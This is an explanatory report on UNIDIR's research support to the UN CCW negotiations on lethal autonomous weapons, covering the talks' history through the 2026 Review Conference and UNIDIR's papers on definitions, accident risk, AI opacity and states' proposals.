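# UNIDIR's support to the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons

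## The Geneva talks and UNIDIR's place in them

Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) are, broadly, weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. States have disputed the exact definition for years. Since 2014 they have met in Geneva to discuss whether such weapons need their own rules, and what those rules should be. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), a UN research institute also based in Geneva, has worked on the subject since before the talks began. It has no vote in the talks, but it writes papers for the diplomats who take part, compares their governments' positions, and runs briefings and exercises for them.

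### A treaty that works by consensus

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). States adopted it in 1980, according to *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)*, a guide by Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament meetings. The convention is mostly a framework, and the prohibitions and restrictions are in its protocols, each covering one kind of weapon, such as mines, incendiary weapons or blinding lasers.

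A protocol binds only the states that join it. The convention has 128 parties, while the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers had 111 in May 2026, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The laser protocol comes up often in debates on LAWS because states banned that weapon before anyone had used it. Many governments want a new protocol that would do something similar for at least some autonomous weapons.

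The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol, a mandate for talks, or even an agenda. In practice, the reluctant states set the limit on what any agreed text can contain. An advantage of the rule is that the military powers whose weapons are at issue have at least acquiesced to whatever passes. In the UN General Assembly, a majority can adopt a resolution over those powers' objections, but the resolution does not bind them.

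### From informal meetings to the Guiding Principles

In 2013 the CCW parties agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts on LAWS. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists three such meetings, in 2014, 2015 and 2016. At their Fifth Review Conference in December 2016, the parties set up a formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017. Every party may take part in the GGE, and non-party states, international organisations and campaign groups also attend.

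The GGE's first report settled that international humanitarian law (IHL), the body of rules that limits how wars are fought, applies fully to LAWS. Delegations have since disagreed about what follows from that. By 2018 they had put forward four options: a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations, a political declaration, further discussion of human-machine interaction and existing legal duties, or no further action because IHL already suffices.

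While these options stayed open, the GGE agreed on 11 non-binding Guiding Principles, ten of them at its 2018 session. Three of those ten concern the law. IHL applies to LAWS; states must determine, when they develop or acquire a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use; and they should consider how the technology might help them comply with IHL. Two more concern responsibility. Humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, since accountability cannot pass to a machine, and armed forces must operate such systems within a responsible chain of human command.

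Another two principles cover development. Designers should assess and reduce risks throughout design, testing and deployment, and consider hacking, theft by terrorist groups and proliferation. The remaining three are ground rules for the debate: policymakers should not anthropomorphise the technology, their measures should not hamper its peaceful uses, and the CCW is an appropriate place to deal with the issue.

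In 2019 the GGE added the eleventh principle, that human-machine interaction should ensure that any use of LAWS complies with international law. This interaction may take different forms and occur at different stages of a weapon's life. The amount needed depends on factors such as the operational context and the system's capabilities. The CCW parties endorsed all eleven principles later that year.

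None of the 11 guiding principles prohibits a weapon, and several restate duties that states already had. But the principle added in 2019 gave the talks the question of what kind of human involvement is enough, and in which circumstances.

UNIDIR had published papers on autonomy and human control since 2014, so delegates could consult them when they negotiated the principles. Digital Watch credits the GGE with developing the text and does not mention UNIDIR in its account of those sessions. States adopted the principles, and the evidence shows only that UNIDIR's papers were available to delegates, not that UNIDIR drafted the text.

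### From deadlock to a draft

In November 2019 the parties gave the GGE the harder task of agreeing on recommendations about a "normative and operational framework", a deliberately broad phrase for whatever rules and practical measures states might accept, binding or not. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work* lists what the chair thought could win consensus, including a duty on states to ensure that a human operator or commander exercises judgement over the operational context. But delegations could not agree on a substantive report. The group held three more sessions in 2021, the last ending on 8 December, but still had not agreed on recommendations when the Sixth Review Conference opened five days later.

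The parties kept the GGE going with modest annual mandates. For 2023 they told it to "intensify the consideration of proposals" and elaborate possible measures, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). In its 2023 report, which was more concrete than earlier ones, the GGE agreed that states should limit the types of targets such weapons engage and the duration and scope of their operations.

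In November 2023 the parties went further and asked the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". "Elements" are building blocks of a possible text. The phrase "without prejudging its nature" left open whether that text would be a treaty, a declaration or something else, and it has remained through every negotiation since. UNODA's page for the 2025 sessions gives the mandate in full.

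Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the talks in this period. He worked from a "rolling text", a draft that he revised after each round of comments. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* includes a version from November 2024, an update from May 2025 and rewrites of single sections made during the sessions. Two more full versions followed, in December 2025 and June 2026.

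The draft took what delegates call the two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons outright and regulates the rest. The November 2024 version included a ban on employing LAWS that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". Weapons that met this requirement would still be subject to conditions on their design and use. The phrase serves much the same purpose as "meaningful human control", the older idea that people must keep more than nominal control over the use of force. It makes explicit that the amount of control required depends on the situation, but states would still have to debate what each situation requires.

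By November 2025, 42 parties thought the draft was good enough to negotiate from. In their joint working paper (United Nations, 2025), they call the two-tier approach "widely supported" and propose to settle any remaining differences during the negotiations. By September 2026, more than 70 states were willing to use the elements as a basis for negotiations, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a count by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of the campaign Stop Killer Robots.

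Sizeable differences remained, however. After In den Bosch gave a briefing in New York in October 2025, UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS* recorded continuing divergence over the scope of the prohibitions, the first of the two tiers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had jointly called for a binding treaty by the end of 2026. According to Al-Monitor (2026), In den Bosch said in March 2026 that the deadline would realistically be missed.

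The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to 日本時事新聞's summary, the report characterises LAWS as a combination of a weapon and technological components that can identify, select and engage targets without operator intervention. This characterisation excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack decide the specific target and the timing. Under the report, states should operate LAWS under responsible human command, limit the types of targets and the duration and area of operations, and be able to deactivate the systems where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and operators' tendency to trust machines too much.

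Reaching consensus weakened the text. The ICRC complained that the GGE had failed to agree on the content of specific prohibitions and restrictions, and had mostly confirmed general principles of IHL. A ban on autonomous weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict was dropped despite broad support. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch similarly complained that the report understates the progress made during the talks, but considered the text a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

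### The Seventh Review Conference

That left the decision to the Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November 2026. On 29 October, 163 states in the General Assembly's disarmament committee had voted for a resolution urging the CCW parties to move to negotiations. Only five voted against, but they included the United States, Russia and Israel, each of which could block a decision in Geneva. China abstained.

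There were three proposals for the next mandate. The United States wanted a non-binding document, arguing that states could update it more easily and apply it without waiting for ratification. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted a protocol within a year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower route to a protocol, described in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The table compares the proposals with the outcome, using figures that 日本時事新聞 compiled from the conference documents.

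| Proposal or decision | Product | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Schialer | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Adopted decision | Instrument of undecided legal nature | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

A dispute over the rights of observers disrupted the opening of the conference, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Russia's objections to the rules of procedure then forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, Reuters reported in The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. The conference was due to finish on Friday 20 November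 but ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday, after the parties had spent hours on a few words.

Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, and the parties settled on a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". UNODA has posted the adopted version of the final document, which will be numbered CCW/CONF.VII/11. It gives the GGE two more years. According to 日本時事新聞, the instrument is to specify the principles and requirements of IHL that apply to LAWS and how states should implement them, and the GGE must also recommend what legal form it should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group will meet on 1–5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and will report to the parties in 2028.

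This is an advance on the 2023 mandate, since the GGE is now to write the instrument itself and not just its elements, but it falls some way short of what around 100 states had asked for. A diplomat from one of them told Reuters that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse". The question of whether the instrument will be legally binding has been postponed to 2028, when the same consensus rule will apply.

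### What UNIDIR is and who pays for it

The General Assembly established UNIDIR in 1980 and approved its statute in 1984. Under the statute, UNIDIR is an autonomous institution within the UN, and one of its tasks is to assist ongoing disarmament negotiations through "objective and factual studies and analyses". UNIDIR does not speak for the UN's member states or for the Secretary-General. Its publications carry a notice that the views expressed are the individual authors' and not necessarily those of the UN, UNIDIR or its sponsors.

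Although UNIDIR is autonomous, its funding has not been secure. Its *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2014), an annual report to the General Assembly, states that voluntary contributions covered the vast majority of the budget and all operational activities. Donors had earmarked about 85 per cent of annual income for specific projects. Microsoft and the governments of Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland funded UNIDIR's work on LAWS in 2021.

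These parties have a stake in the talks. Germany, Norway and Switzerland joined the 2025 paper that called for negotiations. The Netherlands provided the GGE's chair from 2024 to 2026, and a Swiss ambassador, Julien Thöni, presided over the Review Conference. Microsoft sells technology to armed forces. Russia, Israel and the United States, which have most firmly resisted binding rules, are not on the list. Their absence could matter because UNIDIR needs all sides to regard it as neutral.

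None of this shows that a donor altered a finding. Donors are more likely to influence which questions get studied, because a project without a sponsor may never start.

UNIDIR has safeguards for its independence. A board of trustees reviews its programme and finances, the statute protects its autonomy, and the UN's regular budget contributes a subvention that, according to the director, guarantees the independence of the director's post. But the subvention was only $577,800 for 2014 and 2015 together, and the director expected it to cover just 84 per cent of the cost of that post in 2014. On those figures, the statute, the board and their own professional standards protected the researchers much more than core funding did.

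### How it reaches delegates

UNIDIR took up autonomous weapons slightly before the CCW did. The director's 2014 report lists a seminar on lethal autonomous robots on 23 May 2013, a briefing for diplomats in New York later that year, and a meeting of experts on armed drones and robots that December, held with the Geneva Academy, a centre for the study of IHL and human rights. The report is a good record of activity, but its totals for 2013 across all subjects, 21 conferences and seminars and 24 publications, cannot show whether any delegation changed its mind.

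UNIDIR can attend CCW meetings as an observer, and the official report of the parties' November 2025 meeting lists it as one (United Nations, 2025). Attendance is weak evidence of influence, especially here, since the meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will.

UNIDIR gets more time with delegates at side events, which are briefings or panels held alongside the official meeting but outside its agenda and record of decisions. On 3 September 2025, for example, it held a discussion during the lunch break of a GGE session on how IHL applies to LAWS in land, air and naval warfare. A year later, during the GGE's final session, it ran four early-morning workshops, which UNODA lists as open to any delegate on a first-come, first-served basis. The chair's draft report had been circulating for almost eight weeks by then, so it was late in the process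 to influence the report's broad structure, but delegates were still revising the wording that week.

UNIDIR publishes its studies itself and often presents them at side events, as it did in March 2025 with a background paper on states' views of IHL. UNODA's lists of working papers for the GGE sessions of 2023, 2025 and 2026 include none from UNIDIR, whereas the ICRC submitted one in 2026. Delegates can ignore UNIDIR's studies or borrow from them without acknowledgement, so the studies' effect is hard to trace.

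Advising the chair of a negotiation is potentially the most direct route to influence. UNIDIR has done this in other forums. In 2013 it assisted the chair of a General Assembly working group on nuclear disarmament, supplying a background paper and three expert panellists, and it served as consultant to a UN expert group on information security. These were formal roles that UNIDIR was asked or selected to fill. Its documented contacts with the LAWS talks are looser, and mostly consist of the events and papers above. In 2025 the 42 parties thanked the chair, his team and the colleagues assisting him for helping to improve the rolling text, and credited the "expert insights" of the ICRC and non-governmental organisations, but did not mention UNIDIR. The acknowledgement was a courtesy, not a full list of influences, but it is one of the few places where states have said whose expertise they used.

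## Papers explaining concepts and technology

Between 2014 and 2022, UNIDIR published papers, most of them short, for diplomats who had to negotiate about software but were not engineers. The researchers drew on expert meetings, interviews and existing literature on law, engineering and accidents rather than experiments. Such work can distinguish ideas that people often confuse and describe ways in which a weapon might fail, but it cannot establish how often weapons fail in the field.

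### The papers of 2014

When the CCW parties held their first informal meeting in May 2014, they had no agreed name for what they were discussing. People spoke of drones, killer robots and "supervised autonomy", and placed the same weapon at different points on a scale from remote control to full autonomy. UNIDIR's *Framing Discussions on the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014) traces part of the confusion to treating autonomy as a kind of machine. The paper describes autonomy as a characteristic of a function, and users may be able to switch it on or off. For example, a weapon can steer itself to an area and still need a person to choose the target. The paper therefore advises diplomats to ask which functions a weapon performs autonomously.

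They should also look at the variables that make autonomy more or less acceptable, such as how predictable the system is, how often it communicates, what its sensors can tell apart and where it operates. The Phalanx, a gun that protects ships from missiles, has been in US Navy service since 1980 and fires with little or no human control in real time, yet it caused little debate. UNIDIR put this down to a combination of variables: the gun is defensive, shoots at objects and works in uncluttered surroundings. The same autonomy in a city would get a very different reception. (This is an argument about acceptability. Thirty years without much protest do not show that a weapon is safe.)

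Armed forces wanted autonomy for speed, reach and fewer casualties. The researchers doubted some of the promised savings, since software specialists are expensive too. They also warned that the word "lethal" might exclude rubber bullets and attacks on equipment, and that a human "in the loop" adds little if that person presses the fire button whenever a light comes on, an example they took from the British campaign group Article 36.

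Article 36 had also coined the phrase "meaningful human control", by which it meant control over individual attacks. Others soon used it more broadly, to mean control over the weapon as a whole or over some of its functions. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014) gives several reasons for using the phrase anyway. Diplomats can discuss it without technical knowledge. It is consistent with IHL, which already assigns responsibility to people, and it allows for ethical considerations. It also covers two rival ideas, that a weapon should comply predictably with IHL and that a human intention should lie behind every killing.

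But two governments could both endorse meaningful human control and still disagree about the same weapon, because people understand control differently. To some, it means that a person decides on each attack. Others think a reliable design gives enough control even if nobody is watching when the weapon fires. UNIDIR considered whether limits on things like place, time and type of target might make the phrase more specific, but found difficulties with them. Users might restart a weapon that has to stop after a set period, and a weapon designed for the open sea might end up in a city. The American analyst Paul Scharre had objected that one proposed minimum standard would condemn many existing weapons that nobody considers a problem.

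The researchers concluded that the idea was an approach to the discussion, "not a solution" to the technical, legal and moral questions. They did not think it needed a precise definition, since IHL treaties do not define "unnecessary suffering" either. The comparison is fair, although states have had more than a century to work out what "unnecessary suffering" covers.

On 16 October 2014 UNIDIR held a side event on meaningful human control in New York, with Dutch and Swiss support. The programme, *Weapons, technology and human control* (2014), lists talks by Richard Moyes of Article 36 on individual attacks, Hanne Eggen Røislien of the Norwegian Cyber Force on cyberweapons, and John Borrie of UNIDIR on catastrophic accidents. A Swiss ambassador opened the event and a Dutch diplomat closed it. No speaker came from the states that have most firmly resisted binding rules. That November the Washington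 think tank CNAS published a summary of UNIDIR's paper on the concept, *UNIDIR White Paper on Meaningful Human Control* (2014).

### Three ways to define an autonomous weapon

The CCW parties asked the GGE, among other things, to consider a working definition of LAWS. UNIDIR's 2017 primer for the GGE's first session, also in the series *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, sorts the existing proposed definitions into three types.

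A technology-centred definition describes the weapon itself. The CCW has usually dealt with weapons this way, but UNIDIR saw problems with it because engineers can add autonomy to almost any weapon, technical details date quickly, and a defensive system may be physically identical to an offensive one. A human-centred definition describes what people still do. Any government can join that discussion, but it is hard to test whether the human role is real. A task-based definition lists the tasks the machine does alone, usually selecting and attacking targets. It still applies when technology changes, but may include weapons that armed forces have used for years.

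The choice of definition matters a good deal for loitering munitions, which circle over an area, look for a target and dive into it. The Israeli Harpy, which attacks radars, does this without a human approving the specific target. In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts examined the development of such weapons since the 1980s and called for immediate regulation. The table applies the six sample definitions in the 2017 primer to two versions of a hypothetical munition that compares the signals it receives with a preset library and does not learn in flight.

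| Definition | What makes a weapon autonomous | No link after launch | Operator can call off the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | No human supervision, probably able to learn | No | No |
| United Kingdom | Understands higher-level intent and chooses how to act | No | No |
| Netherlands | Selects and engages targets, and nobody can stop it | Yes | No |
| ICRC | Selects and attacks targets without human intervention | Yes | Yes |
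| United States | Selects and engages targets after activation | Depends on who chose the target | Depends on who chose the target |
| Switzerland | Replaces a human, even partly, in tasks that IHL governs | Yes | Yes |

The French and British definitions are based on the machine's capabilities, and a munition that follows preset criteria meets neither. The Dutch definition is human-centred, and whether the munition meets it depends on a radio link. A manufacturer could take the munition out of this category by adding an abort button, even if operators almost never had time to press it. The button would not change how the munition is classified under the ICRC's task-based definition.

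Even the task-based answer depends on what "select" means. UNIDIR pointed out that a person could be said to select the targets by loading the target library, while the munition only matches signals to it. On that reading, hardly any weapon selects targets. The American definition has a similar gap. It treats a munition that an officer sends against a particular radar battery as only semi-autonomous, so a commander might be tempted to call a whole area or class of vehicles the "target" to keep that label.

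The researchers proposed that states use all three approaches in order. States would first agree on the role they wanted people to keep, then identify the tasks where autonomy threatens that role, and finally discuss technical features. The researchers also recommended defining the whole category before debating which part of it to regulate, because some governments were resisting any broad definition for fear that it would cover weapons they already had.

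The GGE's 2026 characterisation is closest to the task-based type. It would seem to cover a munition sent to hunt for radars but not one sent to hit a known radar at a set time. UNIDIR can take little credit for that choice, since the ICRC and the United States had task-based definitions before the primer appeared.

### Why accidents happen

The debate on risk had mostly concerned whether it would be legal or ethical to use weapons that work as intended. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), the invitation to a Geneva side event on 11 April 2016, proposed to look at other risks. In *Unintentional risks*, a set of slides for that event, Borrie (2016) asked whether anyone had systematically mapped what could happen if the weapons did not behave as their designers intended.

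UNIDIR published the full argument later that year in *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016). The paper starts from Charles Perrow's work on industrial disasters. Perrow held that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complex systems have so many connections between parts that operators cannot easily tell which part has failed. Tight coupling means there is no slack between the parts, so a fault in one directly affects the next. Small faults can then combine before anyone understands them. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators disbelieved some of their instruments because the readings did not fit their idea of how the plant could behave.

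UNIDIR expected autonomous weapons to have both properties, or to work within larger systems that did. Machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from data instead of written rules, adds to the difficulty. Even the people running a trained network do not fully understand its logic, and tests cover only the situations that testers think of. A weapon might be trained in an area where any unidentified moving vehicle is a legitimate target, then encounter an ambulance or a bus full of civilians and fail to detect that the situation has changed. The enemy would also be trying to jam or deceive it.

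Engineers usually respond to such risks by adding a backup. But every backup is another component that can interact with the rest in unexpected ways, and people take more risks when they believe a backup will catch their mistakes.

The other familiar safeguard is a human partner who notices when the machine goes wrong. The researchers gave several reasons to doubt that this would be enough:

- Automation can leave operators with a poorer picture of what is going on, because the machine acts without telling them much.
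- The team's design leaves unexpected events to the human, who may then have seconds to work out what the machine is doing.
- People tend to accept a computer's answer and neglect evidence against it, especially under time pressure. This is called automation bias.

Aircraft have crashed while the autopilot was working correctly, because the pilots misunderstood what it was doing. Operators who misunderstand a system in this way do little to prevent accidents and mainly serve as what the researchers called "scapegoats".

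Proponents of a more optimistic school of thought point out that aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and nuclear plants have fewer accidents than one would expect, and credit good organisation, constant training and a preoccupation with failure. UNIDIR replied that safety always competes with other aims. A commander may prefer radio silence to being able to monitor a weapon and shut it down, and will not want the weapon to be so predictable that the enemy can counter it.

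The case against relying on a human supervisor alone seems strong, since it draws on experience in aviation and medicine as well as theory. The claim that accidents are inevitable is less useful, because any machine will have one eventually. A government deciding whether to buy a weapon needs to know how often accidents will happen and whether soldiers doing the same job would make fewer mistakes. The 2016 paper has no figures on either question. Its policy options were a prohibition or moratorium until developers could demonstrate safety, a framework of technical standards and testing, or at the very least a discussion of accidents in the CCW.

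### Black boxes and known unknowns

*The Black Box, Unlocked*, by UNIDIR researcher Arthur Holland Michel, discusses the problem of opaque software. UNIDIR published it on 22 September 2020, during a GGE session, according to *UNIDIR new report on the predictability and understandability in military AI*. Predictability is how well people can anticipate what a system will do, and understandability is how well they can grasp why it does it. A system can have one without the other. A network may give the right answer every time for reasons nobody can explain. A simple program may behave unexpectedly in a chaotic environment even if every line of its code is clear.

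*UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) explains in its summary of the study that a system's predictability and understandability depend on its surroundings and on who is using it. This complicates states' legal reviews of new weapons, because reviewers have to judge from tests how a weapon will behave in combat. They also had no agreed measures of predictability or understandability to apply. In *Mystery Machines*, a UNIDIR release on the study, Holland Michel said that the study also aimed to inspire new thinking on how to overcome these problems.

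A year later, Holland Michel's *Known Unknowns* (2021) turned from the software to the data it receives. It argues that an autonomous system works properly only if the data it collects are complete, accurate, relevant and similar to the data its developers used. War zones are harsh and change quickly, and opponents deliberately interfere with sensors. The system will therefore sometimes receive data unlike anything in its tests, and some of those data will make it fail. Users can be sure that failures will happen, but cannot predict which ones or when.

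Faults that testing does not reveal make it hard to assign responsibility. Suppose a state tests a weapon carefully and finds no sign of a fault that later kills civilians. According to Spazian and colleagues, no one could reasonably blame the commander for ignoring a risk that the review gave no specific reason to expect. Yet everyone involved knew that the weapon would fail somehow, and that general knowledge might be grounds for saying they should have anticipated harm. If it is not, careful people could field a weapon that is certain to cause unintended deaths, and no one would be held responsible for them.

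The dilemma applies most strongly to individual operators. It applies less to the officials who approve a weapon, because they decide how much unexplained failure to accept and can restrict where the weapon is deployed. But the Guiding Principles state only that humans remain responsible, without specifying which humans or how much each must have foreseen.

In a UNIDIR release, Holland Michel calls the failures of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". Soldiers and conventional weapons also fail unpredictably, so the case for special rules must depend on the range of possible failures, or on the chance that one fault will affect every copy of a system at once. Holland Michel's study shows that such failures are plausible, but not how common they are. UNIDIR presented it to delegates at an online side event on 10 August 2021, during that year's GGE talks, according to the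 event notice.

### The operator's controls

Several proposals before the GGE assume that a person can watch a weapon and intervene. That person works through the screens, buttons and software that make up the interface between operator and machine. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), by Ioana Puscas of UNIDIR, draws on interviews with eight experts and on research into automation, including in cars, where engineers have studied the problem for much longer.

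According to Puscas, an interface is an effective means of control only if people can achieve their aims with it and have the training to use it. Artificial intelligence makes both conditions harder to meet. A more complex weapon tends to need a more complex interface. If the weapon keeps learning after deployment, the operator's idea of how it behaves can go out of date, and the operator may then trust it too much or too little.

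The message for delegates was that requiring a human supervisor achieves little without also setting requirements for design and training. Puscas called for additional training for systems that keep learning, and for designers to plan the interaction between human and machine from the start. Displays that show part of a system's reasoning could help operators judge when to trust it. But they also give busy operators more to interpret, and Puscas warned that the extra complexity could compromise human control.

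UNIDIR's other papers from these years include one on ethics and social values, one on cyber operations, a primer on artificial intelligence, and studies of weapons at sea, algorithmic bias and swarms.

### What has dated

The papers' descriptions of the technology are now out of date. In 2016 UNIDIR noted that Google's self-driving cars had covered more than two million kilometres and that the company still wanted much more testing. Waymo, that project's successor, now carries passengers in driverless cars and has published comparisons showing that its cars have markedly fewer injury crashes than human drivers. So engineers can make a system that relies on machine learning very safe in a demanding environment.

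Streets are an easier setting than battlefields, where an enemy is trying to cause mistakes. The papers on weapons lack the kind of evidence on failure rates that comparisons like Waymo's provide.

The 2017 primer's claims about language have become outdated even faster. UNIDIR thought that AI could not yet understand a commander's intent and would not be able to for some time. AI agents now follow long instructions in ordinary language and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The British definition seemed so demanding in 2017 that it covered no existing weapon, but future weapons may soon meet it. UNIDIR also objected that nobody could say how to test whether a weapon "understands" anything, which is still true. Spazian and colleagues' 2021 statement that AI could perform only narrow tasks is also out of date.

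UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) still lists opacity, the "black box" problem, among the risks, along with poor data and bias. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that AI-powered weapons may misclassify targets in unfamiliar conditions. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) first asks whether a process can count as discriminating if no one can explain its outcome. This matters because international humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from military targets.

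### The 2021 digest and the Guiding Principles

By 2021 UNIDIR had produced 15 studies for delegates to read. Spazian and colleagues condensed them into a digest of about ten pages, organised under six themes from the GGE's debates: definitions, weapon characteristics, the human element, responsibility, ethics and legal reviews. Each section summarises the GGE's discussions, then lists UNIDIR's findings and the study behind each one. The digest is a handy index, but its close match with the GGE's agenda is poor evidence of UNIDIR's influence, because Spazian and colleagues chose the themes to fit that agenda.

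The digest's footnotes cite GGE reports, a chair's summary and states' written contributions to show what delegates had discussed, but the digest gives no example of these documents citing a UNIDIR study. Such citations may still exist, since the digest was meant to inform delegates rather than prove impact, though it would have been a natural place to mention them.

Several of the Guiding Principles resemble earlier UNIDIR papers. The principle that human-machine interaction should depend on the operational context and the system's capabilities is close to the variables in the 2014 framing paper. The call to assess risks throughout design and testing fits the 2016 work on accidents. UNIDIR held an event on cyber operations and autonomous weapons in October 2015, and the GGE's chair asked in a 2017 discussion paper whether such weapons could be hacked. Under the 2018 principles, states should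 consider that possibility. UNIDIR's primer mentions both the event and the chair's question, but does not claim that UNIDIR prompted the question.

Others were making the same points, though. The United States had required "appropriate levels of human judgment" in a 2012 directive, and the ICRC was already pressing for human control in 2014. The principles also did not adopt "meaningful human control", the phrase that UNIDIR had examined most closely.

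The limits on targets, duration and area in the GGE's 2026 report are also hard to trace to UNIDIR. UNIDIR had discussed all three in 2014. But as Puscas recounts, the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute proposed a set of practical controls in 2020 that included limits on targets and locations, and the GGE chair's summary of that year's discussions used the same classification. Judging by the documents alone, the wording more likely came from those two organisations than from UNIDIR.

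## Comparisons of states' proposals and legal views

In 2022, UNIDIR's researchers began comparing what states had written about regulating lethal autonomous weapons. In 2025, UNIDIR published a similar study of states' views on international humanitarian law. The researchers organized public documents so that delegates could see where governments agreed.

### The resource paper of 2022 and 2023

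The GGE's mandate for 2022 was to consider proposals. According to Acheson (2022), in *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons*, Russia kept the March session from operating formally, so the chair held three informal online meetings in April and June. New Zealand and Switzerland sponsored a UNIDIR roundtable on the proposals on 30 May. Two UNIDIR researchers drafted a comparison of the proposals for the roundtable, and UNIDIR published it in July, the month of the next formal session.

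That first version, *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies* (Anand and Puscas, 2022), covered six proposals. Two dated from the previous year, but delegates had still referred to them in March. An update with the same title (Anand and Puscas, 2023) added four submissions from July 2022, including China's and Russia's, and replaced an older Latin American text with a newer one.

The researchers chose 11 themes (ten in the first version), such as prohibitions, human control and legal reviews, that covered the proposals and the GGE's earlier debates. For each theme, they made a table of the relevant wording from every proposal and compared the entries to find common language, differences and points that needed more discussion. They put the tables in an annex so delegates could check the analysis against the states' own words.

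The table below groups the ten proposals by the outcome their sponsors wanted, using the researchers' short names.

| Intended outcome | Proposal | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|
| New protocol or other binding instrument | Elements | Chile and Mexico |
| | Roadmap | Ten states, including Argentina and the Philippines |
| | Protocol VI | Eight states, including Argentina and the Philippines |
| Treaty ban on "unacceptable" weapons, national rules for the rest | China Working Paper | China |
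| Prohibitions and limits, legal form left open | Signpost Paper | 23 states, including Austria, New Zealand and Switzerland |
| Political framework for states to apply nationally | Outline | France and Germany |
| | Group Working Paper | France, Germany and five other European states |
| Voluntary good practices | Principles and Good Practices | Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States |
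| Manual on IHL | IHL Document | United Kingdom |
| Better application of existing law | Russia Working Paper | Russia |

The ten proposals had overlapping sponsors, so they were not independent opinions. Every sponsor of the Elements, the Roadmap and Protocol VI also sponsored the Signpost Paper. The common ground that Anand and Puscas find between the Roadmap and the Signpost Paper is therefore largely the result of the same ten governments sponsoring both. The proposals had only 38 sponsors in total, and India, Israel and Pakistan were not among them.

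### What states wanted to prohibit

The researchers found that the widest agreement among states was that armed forces must never use autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL. They also pointed out that states disagree about whether this rule requires new law. Some think existing law already bans such weapons and nothing more is necessary, while others want a treaty.

The dispute came up when delegates discussed the Group Working Paper in July 2022. Acheson reports that Canada wanted the paper to say states "must" not develop or use such weapons, rather than "should" not, because IHL already imposed the obligation.

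Even a descriptive comparison requires judgement. Anand and Puscas list seven proposals as calling for new law, including the Outline and the Group Working Paper. Including these two is debatable because France and Germany had proposed measures for states to apply nationally, and the Group Working Paper describes the weapons it covers as already de facto prohibited. Anand and Puscas also write that all ten proposals rule out developing unlawful weapons, but note two pages later that Russia's paper mentions only their use.

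Several states also wanted to ban weapons that operate without human control. Their bans would cover different weapons, though the wording looks similar. For example, an officer might launch a munition into an area, where it finds and destroys a vehicle that nobody chose in advance. Nobody can recall the munition after launch, and it does not learn. The table gives one reading of how four of the proposals would treat this munition.

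| Proposal | What it would ban | Does the ban cover the munition? |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol VI | Weapons designed for attacks "outside meaningful human control" | Probably |
| Signpost Paper | Weapons that select and engage targets "without any human control" | Only if launching it does not count as control |
| Group Working Paper | Weapons "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command" | Probably not, because an officer launched it |
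| China Working Paper | Weapons with five features, one of them "absence of human intervention and control" | No, because it does not learn |

Anand and Puscas identified differences in the proposals' wording but did not test the proposals on examples like this. States used the terms "appropriate", "sufficient" and "meaningful" control, while the six sponsors of the Principles and Good Practices preferred to refer to human judgement and command. Anand and Puscas also noted that France and Germany would let a machine do part of the work of identifying a target, up to the point of engagement.

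China's ban would be by far the narrowest. It would apply to a weapon that is lethal, operates without people throughout its task, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. According to Acheson, China told the GGE that a weapon must have all of these features to qualify. An abort button would therefore exempt a weapon, as it would under the Dutch definition of an autonomous weapon. IHL already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so the ban would add little to existing law.

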